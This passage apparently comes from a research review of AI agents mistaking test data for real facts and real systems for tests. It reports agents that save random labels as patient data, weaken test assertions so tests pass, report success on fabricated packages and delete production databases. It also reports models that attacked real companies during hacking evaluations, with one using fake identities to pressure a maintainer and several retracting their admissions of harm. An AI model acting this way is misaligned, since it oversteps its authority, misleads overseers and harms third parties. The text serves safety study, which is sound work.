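The checker and the model have the same precision here, but they differ in how they handle misattributed numbers. Of the study's 53 unsupported claims, the model accepted 19 and the checker accepted 7. All 19 that the model accepted were misattributed numbers, and it accepted none of the six that had no source. The model was good at detecting missing values but much worse at detecting values that described something else. An agent reviewing its own report might well have the same weakness, though the study did not test that.

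### Differences between agents

The researchers also ran the checker on 99 whole submissions, which contained 14,577 claims. On average, it certified 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% of those from the other seven agents.

One of the seven was Claude Opus 5.5. The model judge had rated it nearly as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge may check only a few headline results, because it applies two or three traceability criteria to each paper. They did not label enough of that agent's claims to test this hypothesis.

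These gaps probably exaggerate the differences between the agents. The checker found only about a third of the traceable claims in the labelled samples, after correction for sampling. At that rate, it could not certify 76% of any agent's numbers, even if all of them were traceable. It must therefore work better on some agents' files, perhaps because those agents name their results more clearly. A direct comparison of GPT-5.6-Sol with the other agents found no such difference, but it included only 34 of GPT-5.6-Sol's claims. GPT-6-Astra's figure is based on only four submissions.

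### Random labels that became patient data

A traceable number can still be worthless if the data behind it was never real. *GenoMAS* (Liu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes such a case in a system of six cooperating agents that looks for genes linked to diseases. The system uses public datasets that record how active each gene was in samples from many people. To compare the sick with the healthy, it has to extract a label for each sample from free text written by the original researchers.

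The dataset GSE90074 was supposed to provide labels for atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries. When an agent parsed the sample descriptions, it got only a technical remark, "pool of human cell line RNA", so it wrote code to make labels up. The system has a way to record that labels are unavailable, which an agent used before stopping work on a stroke dataset without stroke labels.

| Step | What the agent did | What the data was at that point |
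|---|---|---|
| 1. Extraction | Found no readable disease labels | Real gene measurements without labels |
| 2. Substitution | Assigned 40% of the samples to the disease group at random, with random ages from 40 to 80 and random genders | Placeholder data, which a comment in the code called "synthetic" |
| 3. Linking | Joined the random labels to the real gene measurements | A table that mixed real and placeholder data |
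| 4. Distribution check | Tested whether the labels were too lopsided to analyse, and they passed | The same table |
| 5. Saving | Stored the table as usable | A dataset of atherosclerosis patients and controls, as far as any later step could tell |

The test data became a result at step 5, when the agent saved the table as usable and so in effect claimed that it described real patients. Until then, the random labels could have had a legitimate use, such as checking that the linking code ran. The agent did note that "synthetic clinical data was generated for testing purposes only", but it wrote this in a log for human auditors, not in the table that held the labels. In the code, the labels were in a variable whose name began with `synthetic`, under an entry named after the disease, so the word "synthetic" stayed in the script and did not carry over into the saved data.

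The distribution check could not have caught this, because it flags labels that are nearly all the same, and a random 40% split is fairly balanced. Real data can be less balanced than that. Another agent noted that only 2 of 32 samples in a dataset on esophageal cancer were cases. Rerunning the script would not have helped either, because the agent had fixed the starting point of the random number generator, so the script would assign the same people to the disease group every time.

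Any apparent link between a gene and the disease in this table is due to chance. With 20,000 genes, a simple test of each at the usual 5% level would flag about 1,000 of them. GenoMAS uses a regression method that selects fewer genes, but the method cannot distinguish random labels from real ones. Liu, Li and Wang trace the table only to the point where it was saved, so it is unclear whether the table affected a reported finding.

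They found this behaviour in two of the benchmark's 913 datasets, GSE90074 and GSE87005. They noticed these cases while reading the agents' records, so the count doesn't give a reliable rate. The system's headline success rate of 98.78% only measures whether the code ran and saved its output in the right place, so an analysis of random labels would count as a success.

### Which of these is the wrong-source error?

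These audits contain failures of three kinds, and only one fully meets the definition of a wrong-source error.

| Failure | Example | Where the value came from | Wrong-source error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | A simulated accuracy that the same agent reports as measured | No real experiment | No |
| Misattributed | The baseline's fidelity, reported for the new method | A real run, but not the one named | Usually not |
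| Substituted and then forgotten | Random labels saved as patient data | Placeholder data | Yes |

An invented number doesn't meet the definition because the agent didn't read it from anywhere. A misattributed number comes closer, since it passes the value check but fails the source check, as the seeded customer count did. But the definition also requires test material, and the baseline run was a real experiment. The study's "wrong source" label would also cover a number taken from a trial run on toy data, so its four-in-five figure doesn't show how often test material was involved.

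GenoMAS also produced something like misattribution with real data. When asked for labels for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a brain disorder, an agent used a measurement of intestinal damage from a celiac disease study.

The random labels meet all three conditions: the later steps read them correctly, they were placeholder data, and the system used them as facts about patients. "Forgotten" describes the outcome, but the agent had written the note and may not have literally forgotten. It may have lost track of what the table contained, or it may have finished the task in the only way that would pass. The published excerpts don't show which.

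MLR-Bench shows that fabricating a result and mistaking simulated data for a real result can look the same. An auditor who sees only the finished paper can't tell whether one model simulated a figure and reported it, or a second model copied the figure from input that didn't identify it as simulated. To find out, the auditor would need to know which model wrote the value and what input the next model received.

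The checker would not necessarily help with either. If a results file links a gene to atherosclerosis with a strength of 0.731, and the paper reports 0.731 for that gene, the words and the value match, so the checker could certify the claim even though the patients' labels were random. It traces a number back to a recorded result but does not check whether the inputs to that result were real.

The same limit applies to the enterprise-plan example. The checker would skip the count of 12 because it ignores whole numbers. A version that included them might well certify the count, which is wrong for the company but matches a saved query result containing the words "enterprise" and "customers" and the value 12. In a research project, the experiment's own records usually show what a number should be, so an auditor with the folder can often find the correct value. But a software project's folder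 may hold only the development copy, and an auditor would have to query production to find the other 4,298 customers.

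## Mocks and placeholder data in agents' everyday coding work

Coding agents mostly produce commits, which are saved changes to a project's code, rather than papers whose numbers an auditor could trace. Some of these commits add new test material. Researchers have counted how often agents add mocks and compared those mocks with ones people wrote, but they have not measured how often agents then mistake a mock for a fact about the real system.

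### How often agents add mocks

Hora and Robbes examined 1,254,878 commits from 2025 in 2,168 GitHub projects. Each project was mainly in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and contained a settings or instruction file for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. They attributed a commit to an agent if the commit's author or co-author field contained the name of one of these agents or another popular one. They checked 500 of the attributed commits by hand and found no mistakes, but this check doesn't cover agents' commits that they missed. If a developer commits an agent's test without crediting the agent, the commit counts as human work, which probably makes agents' and humans' commits look more alike than they are.

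To find mocks, the researchers looked in test files for newly added names containing words such as "mock", "stub", "fake" or "dummy". They checked 100 commits by hand and confirmed 94 of them.

| | Agents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| All commits | 48,563 | 1,206,315 |
| Commits that change tests | 11,035 (23%) | 158,326 (13%) |
| Commits that add mocks to tests | 3,934 | 40,966 |
| Mock commits as a share of test commits | 36% | 26% |
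| Mock commits as a share of all commits | 8.1% | 3.4% |

Of the agent commits that change tests, 36% add mocks, which is about 8% of all agent commits. The paper's abstract gives 36% as the share of all agent commits, which is impossible because only 23% of them change tests.

By that broader measure, agents add mocks 2.4 times as often as others, mainly because they change tests 1.7 times as often, but also because their test changes are 1.4 times as likely to add mocks. Within the same project, the difference in mocking is modest. In 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others. In 282 projects with fewer agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a difference that Hora and Robbes class as negligible.

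Frequent mocking gives agents more chances to mistake test data for facts, but it doesn't show how often they do. An agent that adds a mock normally knows it is a mock because it has just written it. The risk comes later, when another agent reads the file or the same agent returns to it without remembering that it wrote the mock.

The mocks in this study are also among the least likely to mislead, because the researchers could find them only by names such as `FAKE_STATIONS`. They would have missed a file of lifelike customer records without such a name. Some projects ask agents for lifelike data. Agents added mocks in 61 of their 87 test commits to Home Assistant, a home-automation project whose instruction file includes the line "Use fixtures with realistic JSON data".

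### What the generated mocks get wrong

*Executable but Unfaithful*, the study that introduced MockBench, shows how tests can pass even when their mocks are wrong. The researchers prepared 165 sets of tests for code from real Java and Python projects. From each set, they removed the mocks, the stubs' prepared answers, and the mock assertions, which check how the program called a stand-in. Six models and three agents had to write the missing parts. The agents could not see the code of the components they were replacing, so they had to infer how those components behaved from the code that used them.

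All three agents ran on the model DeepSeek-v4-pro. They produced passing tests for 71% to 89% of the Java tasks, compared with 44% for the model alone. But the agents' tests were not consistently closer to the originals. For the values that Python stubs return, the model alone scored 64% and the agents averaged 49%, on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong values. Return values were the hardest part of a stub to get right because they usually don't appear in the code under test.

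The researchers then sorted the differences between generated and reference tests into three classes:

| Class of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mock object | The test leaves a real component in place or builds a real object instead of a mock | A test for Apollo, a configuration system, uses a real configuration object |
| Stub | A prepared answer is missing, too general or different from the reference | A stub for a trading library returns a series of ones where the reference returns varied numbers |
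| Mock assertion | A check on the program's calls is missing or too weak | A test for Hadoop, a data-processing system, no longer checks several calls |

Agents mostly made assertion errors, which appeared in 67% of the Java tests analysed and 82% of the Python tests. More than 44% of the tests in each language were missing assertions. The model working alone more often got stubs wrong, in 71% of the Java tests and 69% of the Python tests.

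These percentages are rough because they appear to come from small groups of tests. They fit totals of 27 Java and 65 Python tests for the agents, and 7 Java and 16 Python tests for the model alone. The paper's figure of 660 runnable tests is the total number of attempts (165 tasks times four systems), some of which never produced a test that ran.

In one case, Claude Code wrote a test for Zipkin, a tool that traces requests through a system. The test checked for one call to a function, while the reference test required exactly two. When its test failed, Claude Code weakened the check to "at least once". The test then passed, but it could no longer detect an unwanted third call.

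Weak checks also made the tests worse at finding faults. The researchers put small faults into the programs, such as a duplicated or missing call, and kept those that the reference assertions caught. The agents' tests caught 60% to 71% of them in Java and 70% to 90% in Python.

A difference from the reference isn't always a mistake, though. For example, a series of ones is enough for a test that only checks the length of a result.

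### When a passing test confirms nothing

The two studies' findings suggest that circular confirmation is possible. Suppose an agent has to write a function that gets a customer's rate limit from an outside billing service. It can't reach the service, but it is 80% sure that the reply has a field called `limit`. The field is actually called `rate_limit`.

| Part | Content | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
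| Function | Reads the field `limit` | The agent's belief |
| Mock | Returns `{"limit": 600}` | The same belief |
| Test | Checks that the function returns 600 | The mock |
| Real service | Returns `{"rate_limit": 600}` | The service's own code |

The test passes because the function and the mock use the same name. It would also have passed if the agent had been right about the service, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the field is called `limit` remains

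(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8.

The passing test is evidence that the function returns the number it reads, but not that the service sends the number under that field name. If the agent now reports that the connection to the billing service works, it is treating its guess about the field name as confirmed by a mock built from that same guess. A mock copied from a recorded reply would have exposed the mistake, because the field name would have come from the service.

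An agent that writes a mock from a guess is inventing details. The wrong-source error happens later, when an agent reads the mock and cites it as evidence about the real service. An agent that opens the project a month later is in an even worse position than the first, because it finds `limit` in both the function and the mock, along with a passing test, and could easily mistake one guess for three pieces of evidence.

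Neither study observed this whole sequence, so its frequency is unknown. There is some reason to expect it where checking is hardest. *Executable but Unfaithful* cites a finding by Spadini and colleagues that 83% of tests with mocks replaced components that were hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable.

In *Why 100% Test Coverage Almost Killed My Trading Bot*, developer Lawrence Liu reports that a sub-agent built a program to monitor live cryptocurrency prices in 17 minutes. Its tests ran every line of the code and passed, and the sub-agent called the program ready for production, but the program had never connected to the real price feed. The code and the mocks both used a field called `coin`, which the feed called `s`, so the program crashed on the first real message. Seven rounds of review found 19 bugs in all. The blog post is undated and written in the voice of an AI trader, so it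 is weak evidence, but the mistake it describes is almost exactly the one in the example.

Agents can also replace a whole software package with one they made up. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects that needed a package they could not obtain, for instance because it was on a company's private network. The project's tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute package or changed the tests, so the correct response was to report that it could not set up the project. The experimenters did not rely on the systems' reports of success, because one system, SetupX, had reported success when the tests passed on fabricated packages.

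### Placeholder data in finished applications

Invented data can also reach a program's users. Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. It tested the tools in November 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

One of the applications was a journal with a button for generating a short summary of the day's entry. This required calling an outside AI service with a key (a password for programs). The agent used a placeholder key instead of asking the user for a real one, so the call failed and the application displayed a sentence the agent had written into the code: "Today was a good day…"

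A programmer might reasonably use both the placeholder key and the fixed sentence in an early prototype, but together they produce a false summary that looks real. Users would notice after a terrible day but might not after a good one. The agent probably invented the key and the sentence, so it may not have misread anything. The user is the one likely to mistake the sentence for a fact, because they can't see where it came from.

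In another version of the journal, the application recorded the failure in a developer log and left "Generating…" on the screen. This also hides the error, but it doesn't present invented data as real. DAPLab doesn't report how often either outcome occurs.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 confirmed security failures that agents' passing tests had concealed. In four of them, the agent made the related mistake of keeping an unsafe setting from the material it had received, such as a default password or a debugging switch. Some of these cases may be wrong-source errors, since a default password is often a placeholder and the agent used it as a real setting. Because all 170 cases are known failures, the figure doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake across all the code they write.

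An agent can produce placeholder data in its replies as well as in its code. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) describes a test conversation with a deployed flight-search agent whose search never ran. When the user asked for flights under 30,000 points, the agent listed flight UA123 for 25,000 and DL789 for 28,000. The user then raised the limit, and the agent added three more flights without searching. The round prices and simple flight numbers resemble sample data, but the agent invented them rather than reading them in a file or tool output. An alternative design returned an empty table in the same situation, which would at least prompt the user to try again.

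### Silent fallbacks

The journal's fixed sentence is a silent fallback, in which a program substitutes another value after a failure and continues without a warning. In the billing example, a fallback would make the wrong field name much harder to notice. If the function returned 100 whenever it couldn't find `limit`, it would give every customer a limit of 100 instead of crashing, and the test would still pass because the mock does contain `limit`.

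There seems to be no controlled experiment on how often agents write silent fallbacks. The closest evidence is from *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), which compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 written by people. An automatic scanner searched them for code that hides failures, such as a function that returns "ok" even when it could not save the data. It found 0.435 serious problems per file in the AI code, 1.8 times the 0.242 in the human code. The AI code had the higher rate in JavaScript, Python and TypeScript alike.

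Parris suggests that training causes this difference. Human raters penalize crashes more heavily than wrong answers, so a model may learn to avoid visible failure. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it because it doesn't include models trained in different ways.

The ratio of 1.8 also needs some caution:

- Parris worked alone and used a scanner he had designed to find the pattern he expected.
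- The scanner counts suspicious code, not harm. Some fallbacks are deliberate and useful.
- It places fallbacks that may be acceptable in its lowest category of severity, so the figure for serious problems mostly reflects other ways of hiding a failure.
- The AI files came from 135 projects and the human files from 279 others, so differences between the projects may explain part of the gap.

Parris also had a language model look for the same problems, and it reported only one for every 44 the scanner found. He attributes this to the same tendency to hide failures. The gap could also arise because the scanner flags a lot of harmless code.

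Parris's ratio is also an average across agents that may differ widely, so it might not apply to any particular one. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of agents' contributions to real projects, finds that on several measures, code quality differs more among agents than between agents and people.

Fallbacks can also prevent tests from detecting an agent's mistakes. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes a change to the shell Nushell in which an agent replaced a specific check with code that suppressed errors much more broadly. The tests still passed because an existing fallback elsewhere in the program happened to catch the error.

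The reader of a fallback value may increasingly be another agent, which has to decide whether a normal-looking reply reflects a real result. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested a similar decision with live online services that can return neither records nor an error message when a request uses a term they don't recognize. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. Agents gave a false negative answer in 41% of these cases, and in 28% they did so without any caution. In another 12% they made up a figure, such as "5 to 7 million engineers". Agents tried a different term in 11 of the 94 runs but never recovered the data.

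Most of the replies included some caution, so these agents weren't accepting every empty result. A fallback value might be harder to doubt, though, because a rate limit of 100 looks like an answer, while an empty result at least suggests that something could be missing.

### Developers' own accounts

Some developers describe mistakes in ordinary work that are closer to the wrong-source error. Their reports can help show how a mix-up happens, but they are weak evidence, especially of how often it happens, because people write about memorable failures, usually give only their own side, and don't count the times nothing went wrong.

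In *Five Corrections*, Rafael Costa describes asking an agent to recommend a database setting for his company's application. The agent retrieved 30 days of monitoring data, which showed hundreds of connections at peak times and occasional deadlocks (two operations blocking each other). It read the data correctly and based its recommendation on it. Costa had to point out that the figures described a group of database servers the application shared with other services, and that the application had few users and made only a fraction of the connections.

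The figures came from a live system, so this was misattribution and not a wrong-source error as defined here. The agent's second mistake was closer to one. It retrieved database statistics from another monitoring tool without checking whether they combined production with staging and development, although the tool listed the environments separately and the project's documentation explained the division. Costa doesn't report whether the statistics were mixed. If they were, the agent was treating activity on test copies as evidence about production.

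Both mistakes resemble the enterprise-plan example, where the client returned a count of 12 without naming the database. Costa argues that monitoring data doesn't show which application or environment it describes, so someone has to know how the system is arranged. He also thinks the agent had enough information to be suspicious, because hundreds of connections were far too many for an application with so few users. After he corrected the agent, it made a recommendation that he put into use.

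Test data can also mislead agents about the program they are testing. In *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, Christopher Meiklejohn describes a night when 49 of 168 automated test runs failed on his app for live-music fans. Agents had written nearly all of the app and its tests, including the seed data the tests shared. Many tests used the same invented user, `e2etester`. When an agent signed this user up for a show so that one test would pass, another test failed because it required the show to have exactly one attendee.

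In another case, the seed file no longer matched the database's structure, so some songs failed to load and searches for them returned nothing, as if the search feature were broken. Agents working on unrelated changes each investigated the failures and fixed the visible symptom. Meiklejohn estimates that failures of this kind wasted about two million tokens. The agents were treating a fault in the test data as evidence about the app, though he doesn't quote their reasoning. A person with the same error messages might have started in the same place.

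One of the failures involved the opposite mistake. A database update meant to correct the record of a user called `queenofthemean` stopped with an error in every newly built test database because she wasn't there. Whoever wrote the update had apparently assumed that a user in one copy of the database would exist in all of them.

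## The opposite error: real systems taken for tests

The faulty update in Meiklejohn's project only stopped some tests from running. An agent that mistakes a live system for a test copy can do far more damage, because people treat copies as disposable and let agents wipe them, rebuild them or practise attacks on them.

Both errors begin when an agent doesn't establish which system it is connected to. In the enterprise-plan example, the agent reported 12 customers because a stored setting sent its database client to the development copy. If the setting had held production's address and the manager had asked the agent to clear out the demonstration data, the agent, again without checking, could have deleted the records of 4,310 real customers.

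A cue that reduces one error can increase the other. If a team warns its agent that data in the project is often fake, the agent may stop reporting seeded counts as company figures, but it may also mistake a real customer table for sample data and empty it. The rule "treat every database as production" would protect the real table but encourage the agent to report the seeded count of 12 as a company figure.

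What an agent should do when it is unsure depends on what it is about to do. Let *p* be the probability that a database is real, *L* the loss from deleting a real one and *g* the benefit of deleting a copy. Deleting makes sense only if

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *g*.

If deleting a copy saves ten minutes and deleting the real database destroys 500 hours of work, deletion is worthwhile only if *p*, the chance that the database is real, is below about 1 in 3,000. An agent that is 90% sure it has reached the development copy should therefore leave the database alone, as if it were real. It should also not report the count as production's, as if the data were fake. A visible hostname helps with both decisions because the agent can use it to identify the database, whereas a general warning only changes the agent's estimate of *p*.

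### Three deleted databases

In July 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied a personal project's production database on Supabase, according to the developer's report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*. The agent was repairing the database's structure with Prisma, a tool that keeps a database in line with a program's code. It ran a comparison command that gave the production database's address as the shadow database's, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer, who had given the agent access to production, later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

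A shadow database is a disposable second database in which Prisma replays a project's past database changes to work out what the real one should look like. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow this, so someone has to supply the address of one.

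The misconfiguration is clear, but nothing published shows what the model believed. It may have taken the production database for a spare copy, which would be the opposite error. It may equally have known that the address was production's but not that Prisma would wipe the database there. Madden blames such losses on tools rather than agents. He leads Prisma's engineering and was announcing a version without shadow databases, so he had a reason to favour that explanation, though it fits this case fairly well.

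More is known about how Alexey Grigorev lost the database of his course site, DataTalks.Club, in February 2026. He managed the site with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes the steps:

1. He began work on a second website from a new laptop, with the state file still on his old one. Terraform found no record of existing infrastructure and started to create everything again.
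2. He stopped it and asked his agent, Claude Code, to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old state file across in an archive so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old file replaced the current one.
4. The agent proposed deleting the rest with `terraform destroy`, which removes everything in the state file. Grigorev let it run.

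The command would have been right for the duplicates, but the state file now described production, so the command deleted the production database, network and load balancers, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see.

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he had told the agent not to touch production and didn't know the state had changed. The agent justified the command by saying that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. This suggests that it also treated the state file as still listing the duplicates, even though it had itself replaced the file. Fortune (2026) blames a setup mistake that confused the automation about what was "real". That mistake produced the duplicates, but the deletion also required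 the later swap of the state file, which left Terraform with an accurate record of production.

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 in the staging environment. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane reports that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single request. The volume held the production data and its backups. The agent later gave a written explanation of its actions.

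When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. If that account is right, the agent held a false belief about what the volume contained. But it wrote the account after learning of the damage and in answer to an accusation, and a model could write the same explanation from the session's record regardless of why it had acted.

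The token's permissions were also much too broad. Crane had created it to manage web domains, but it gave access to his whole account. He says that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. A narrower token might have stopped the deletion, but it would not have corrected the agent's guess. Railway later recovered the data.

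### Real systems inside a simulated exercise

The database incidents left little record of what the agents were thinking. Anthropic has far more evidence about four incidents in which its models broke into outsiders' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find a secret on a fictional company's machines. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration by Anthropic and its testing partner let them reach the internet.

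| Model | What happened | How the model described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its assigned target shut down | Part of a sealed replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
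| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one, and took data about its users | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after accidentally cutting off its own target | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covered all of these except the Opus 4.6 incident, which the company had yet to find. It attributed them mainly to an honest but false belief that the targets weren't real. The prompt had ruled out internet access, and such exercises often include realistic details, so those details weren't clear evidence that a target was real. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The harness is the software that runs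 a model during a test, and alignment is whether a model acts as its developers intend.

Even in July, some evidence fitted this explanation poorly. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was simulated. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model recognized that its target was real and continued.

On September 9, after a longer investigation, Anthropic changed its assessment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) names two failings: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify an action) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). The company also conceded that it had been wrong in July to state the models' beliefs so firmly when its only evidence was the models' own account.

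### What happened when researchers edited the evidence

In one test for bias, a separate fresh copy of the model judged each tool output from the Mythos 5 incident without seeing the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted its evidence that way at only 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation at 72% of its actions and didn't address the question at the rest.

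Some of this gap could be reasonable. The fresh copies didn't have the prompt that ruled out internet access, and a model that had it should have needed stronger evidence. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign of reality was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After five independent signs, the odds would be 243 to 99 in favour of the real internet, a probability of about 71%. The prompt could therefore justify the model's belief that it was in a simulation at first, but hardly for a session of more than 1,800 actions. However, the signs weren't fully independent, since a sufficiently thorough replica would have produced all of them.

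Anthropic then tested whether the stated belief affected what the model did. The researchers went back to two points in the session, one where Mythos 5 was exploring the network and one where it was about to commit to publishing the package. They edited the preceding output to make the network look more real or more fake, for example by changing the certificate information that identifies a server, and then let the model continue.

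At the point of commitment, adding signs of a real network made the model much more likely to write that its target might be real (from about 11% of replays to 88%), but barely changed its actions. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, whether the added evidence pointed to a real network, a fake one or neither. At the earlier point, it did so in 74% to 89% of replays, again with no clear effect from the evidence. In one replay, it noted that the registry looked real, or like "a very complete simulation", and went ahead.

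The model did behave differently when the researchers added a line saying that the server was live on the public internet and not an imitation. It never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. Its behaviour thus depended on whether the target was real, but only when the evidence left no room for another interpretation. By the calculation at the start of this section, the possible harm meant that the model should have stopped unless it was nearly certain that the system was fake.

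The model's own recent actions also seem to have made it more likely to continue. A reminder that only the named machines were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's turns came in between.

The model answered differently when questioned at different points in the session. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of replies that its actions might affect real systems. About 180 actions later, the figure was around 15%, although evidence that the internet was real had kept accumulating. It fell almost to zero after the first compaction, then rose to between 30% and 40% after the second. The first summary may have left out a doubt, much as summaries changed the agent's findings in Woolford and Suzuki's study, but Anthropic reports only the timing, not the cause.

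The wording of the question also mattered. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, up from 13%, when the researchers described the reply as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. At least some of these answers can't have been honest reports of a settled belief.

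Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation contained a sign that they were real. This could mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down. But such tools can invent content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

### Two models that responded differently

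The internal research model did more to check whether its targets were real. It used about 50,000 tokens testing the internet before wrongly concluding that it was in a replica. Near the end of its run, it recognized that a target was a real company and withdrew. In July, Anthropic had said that the behaviour it most wanted to see was a model stopping unprompted when it recognized a real target.

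That withdrawal looks lucky, because the model withdrew within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays that started from the point where it had stopped. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but it might never stop if the same reasoning recurred in each stretch.

Unlike Mythos 5, this model changed its actions with the evidence. It never withdrew when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one or made other details look fake. When they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it withdrew every time. That statement may have worked partly as an instruction, so a belief the model formed by itself might be less effective. In another test, the researchers told the model it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. It then always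 gave up within four turns of finding its target gone, which suggests that pressure to finish contributed to the attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 wasn't confused about whether its target was real. Asked at various points, it said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorization to enter the system 75% of the time. It reasoned that the company must belong to the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name. It had mistaken the scope of the test, so more evidence that the company existed made no difference:

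| Added to the session | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner stating that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per row. If that is the count, the registration record changed the outcome of only one replay. The banner prevented most of the attacks, even though it contained no new evidence that the company was real. The useful question to ask Opus 4.7 was who had given permission. When the researchers asked who had granted access to a real company's production system, it conceded every time that nobody had. Unprompted, it raised ownership or authorization in only 1.5%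 of replays.

The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption. It never called its environment simulated, but 87% of its reasoning passages described its targets as part of the exercise. It also repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it. Anthropic has investigated this incident less thoroughly than the others.

Anthropic was assessing its own models, often with other models as graders, so the absolute percentages are uncertain. Comparisons between edited and unedited sessions are more reliable, because any consistent bias in a grader should affect both. But these comparisons cover only a few sessions, and the models were continuing behaviour that had begun before the edit.

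### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, had a similar incident, though its agents had been given internet access deliberately rather than through a hidden network fault. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, with the developers' safety filters off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

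Some of the prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe the exercise had no solution within its intended scope. This may have pushed the agent to look elsewhere, but it also acted this way in some runs where it had what it needed. AISI wrote in August that it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. The deception doesn't settle this, because the agent would have needed to deceive the maintainer whether it thought he was a real person or a character whose approval the exercise required.

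AISI investigated further by rebuilding the exercise as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its human targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. In a post about the investigation, AISI (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Other developers' models behaved similarly, though less markedly.

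These results, from an outside organization, agree with the main finding of Anthropic's edited sessions that what the model acknowledged about real people or systems affected its actions much less than one would expect. They also share a weakness with those sessions. The replications really were simulations, so a model that called its target simulated was right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in such tests as important evidence of misalignment.

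This weakness makes it hard to tell whether newer models have improved. In Anthropic's own simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The improvement would probably carry over to real systems if it came from better training, but it might not if it depends on the models suspecting a test.

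### How models tell a test from real use

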